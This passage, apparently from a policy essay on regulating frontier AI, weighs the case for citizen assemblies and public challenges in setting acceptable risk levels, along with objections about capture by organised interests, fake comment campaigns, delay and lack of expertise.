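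An assembly could help decide how much risk the public should have to accept, which the FRONTIER Act leaves largely undefined. Experts can estimate the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon, but their training gives them no special authority to decide what probability is acceptable to everyone else. An assembly would be a poor way to make urgent decisions, such as whether to shut down a model immediately.

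### Objections to public participation

Organised groups may dominate any process that is open to everyone. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied public comments on 40 US federal rules and found that agencies tended to change the rules in the direction that businesses wanted. Comment counts can also be inflated. New York's Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. AI makes such campaigns cheaper. Regulators can respond by judging petitions on their evidence instead of counting them, and choosing an assembly's members by lottery makes it harder to pack. A publicly funded advocate can speak for people who are not organised.

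Delay is a more serious problem when the public participates before a decision is made. If anyone could hold up a model's release by filing an objection, rivals would do so. A right to challenge inaction causes less delay, because the company can carry on unless a regulator or court orders it to stop.

Critics' doubts that ordinary people know enough to oversee frontier AI apply to only some of the work. Most people could not judge whether a test environment is secure, and a regulator should not let them try, but much useful oversight takes less expertise. The Midas Project, for example, only had to read OpenAI's framework and look for the risk tiers in its published reports.
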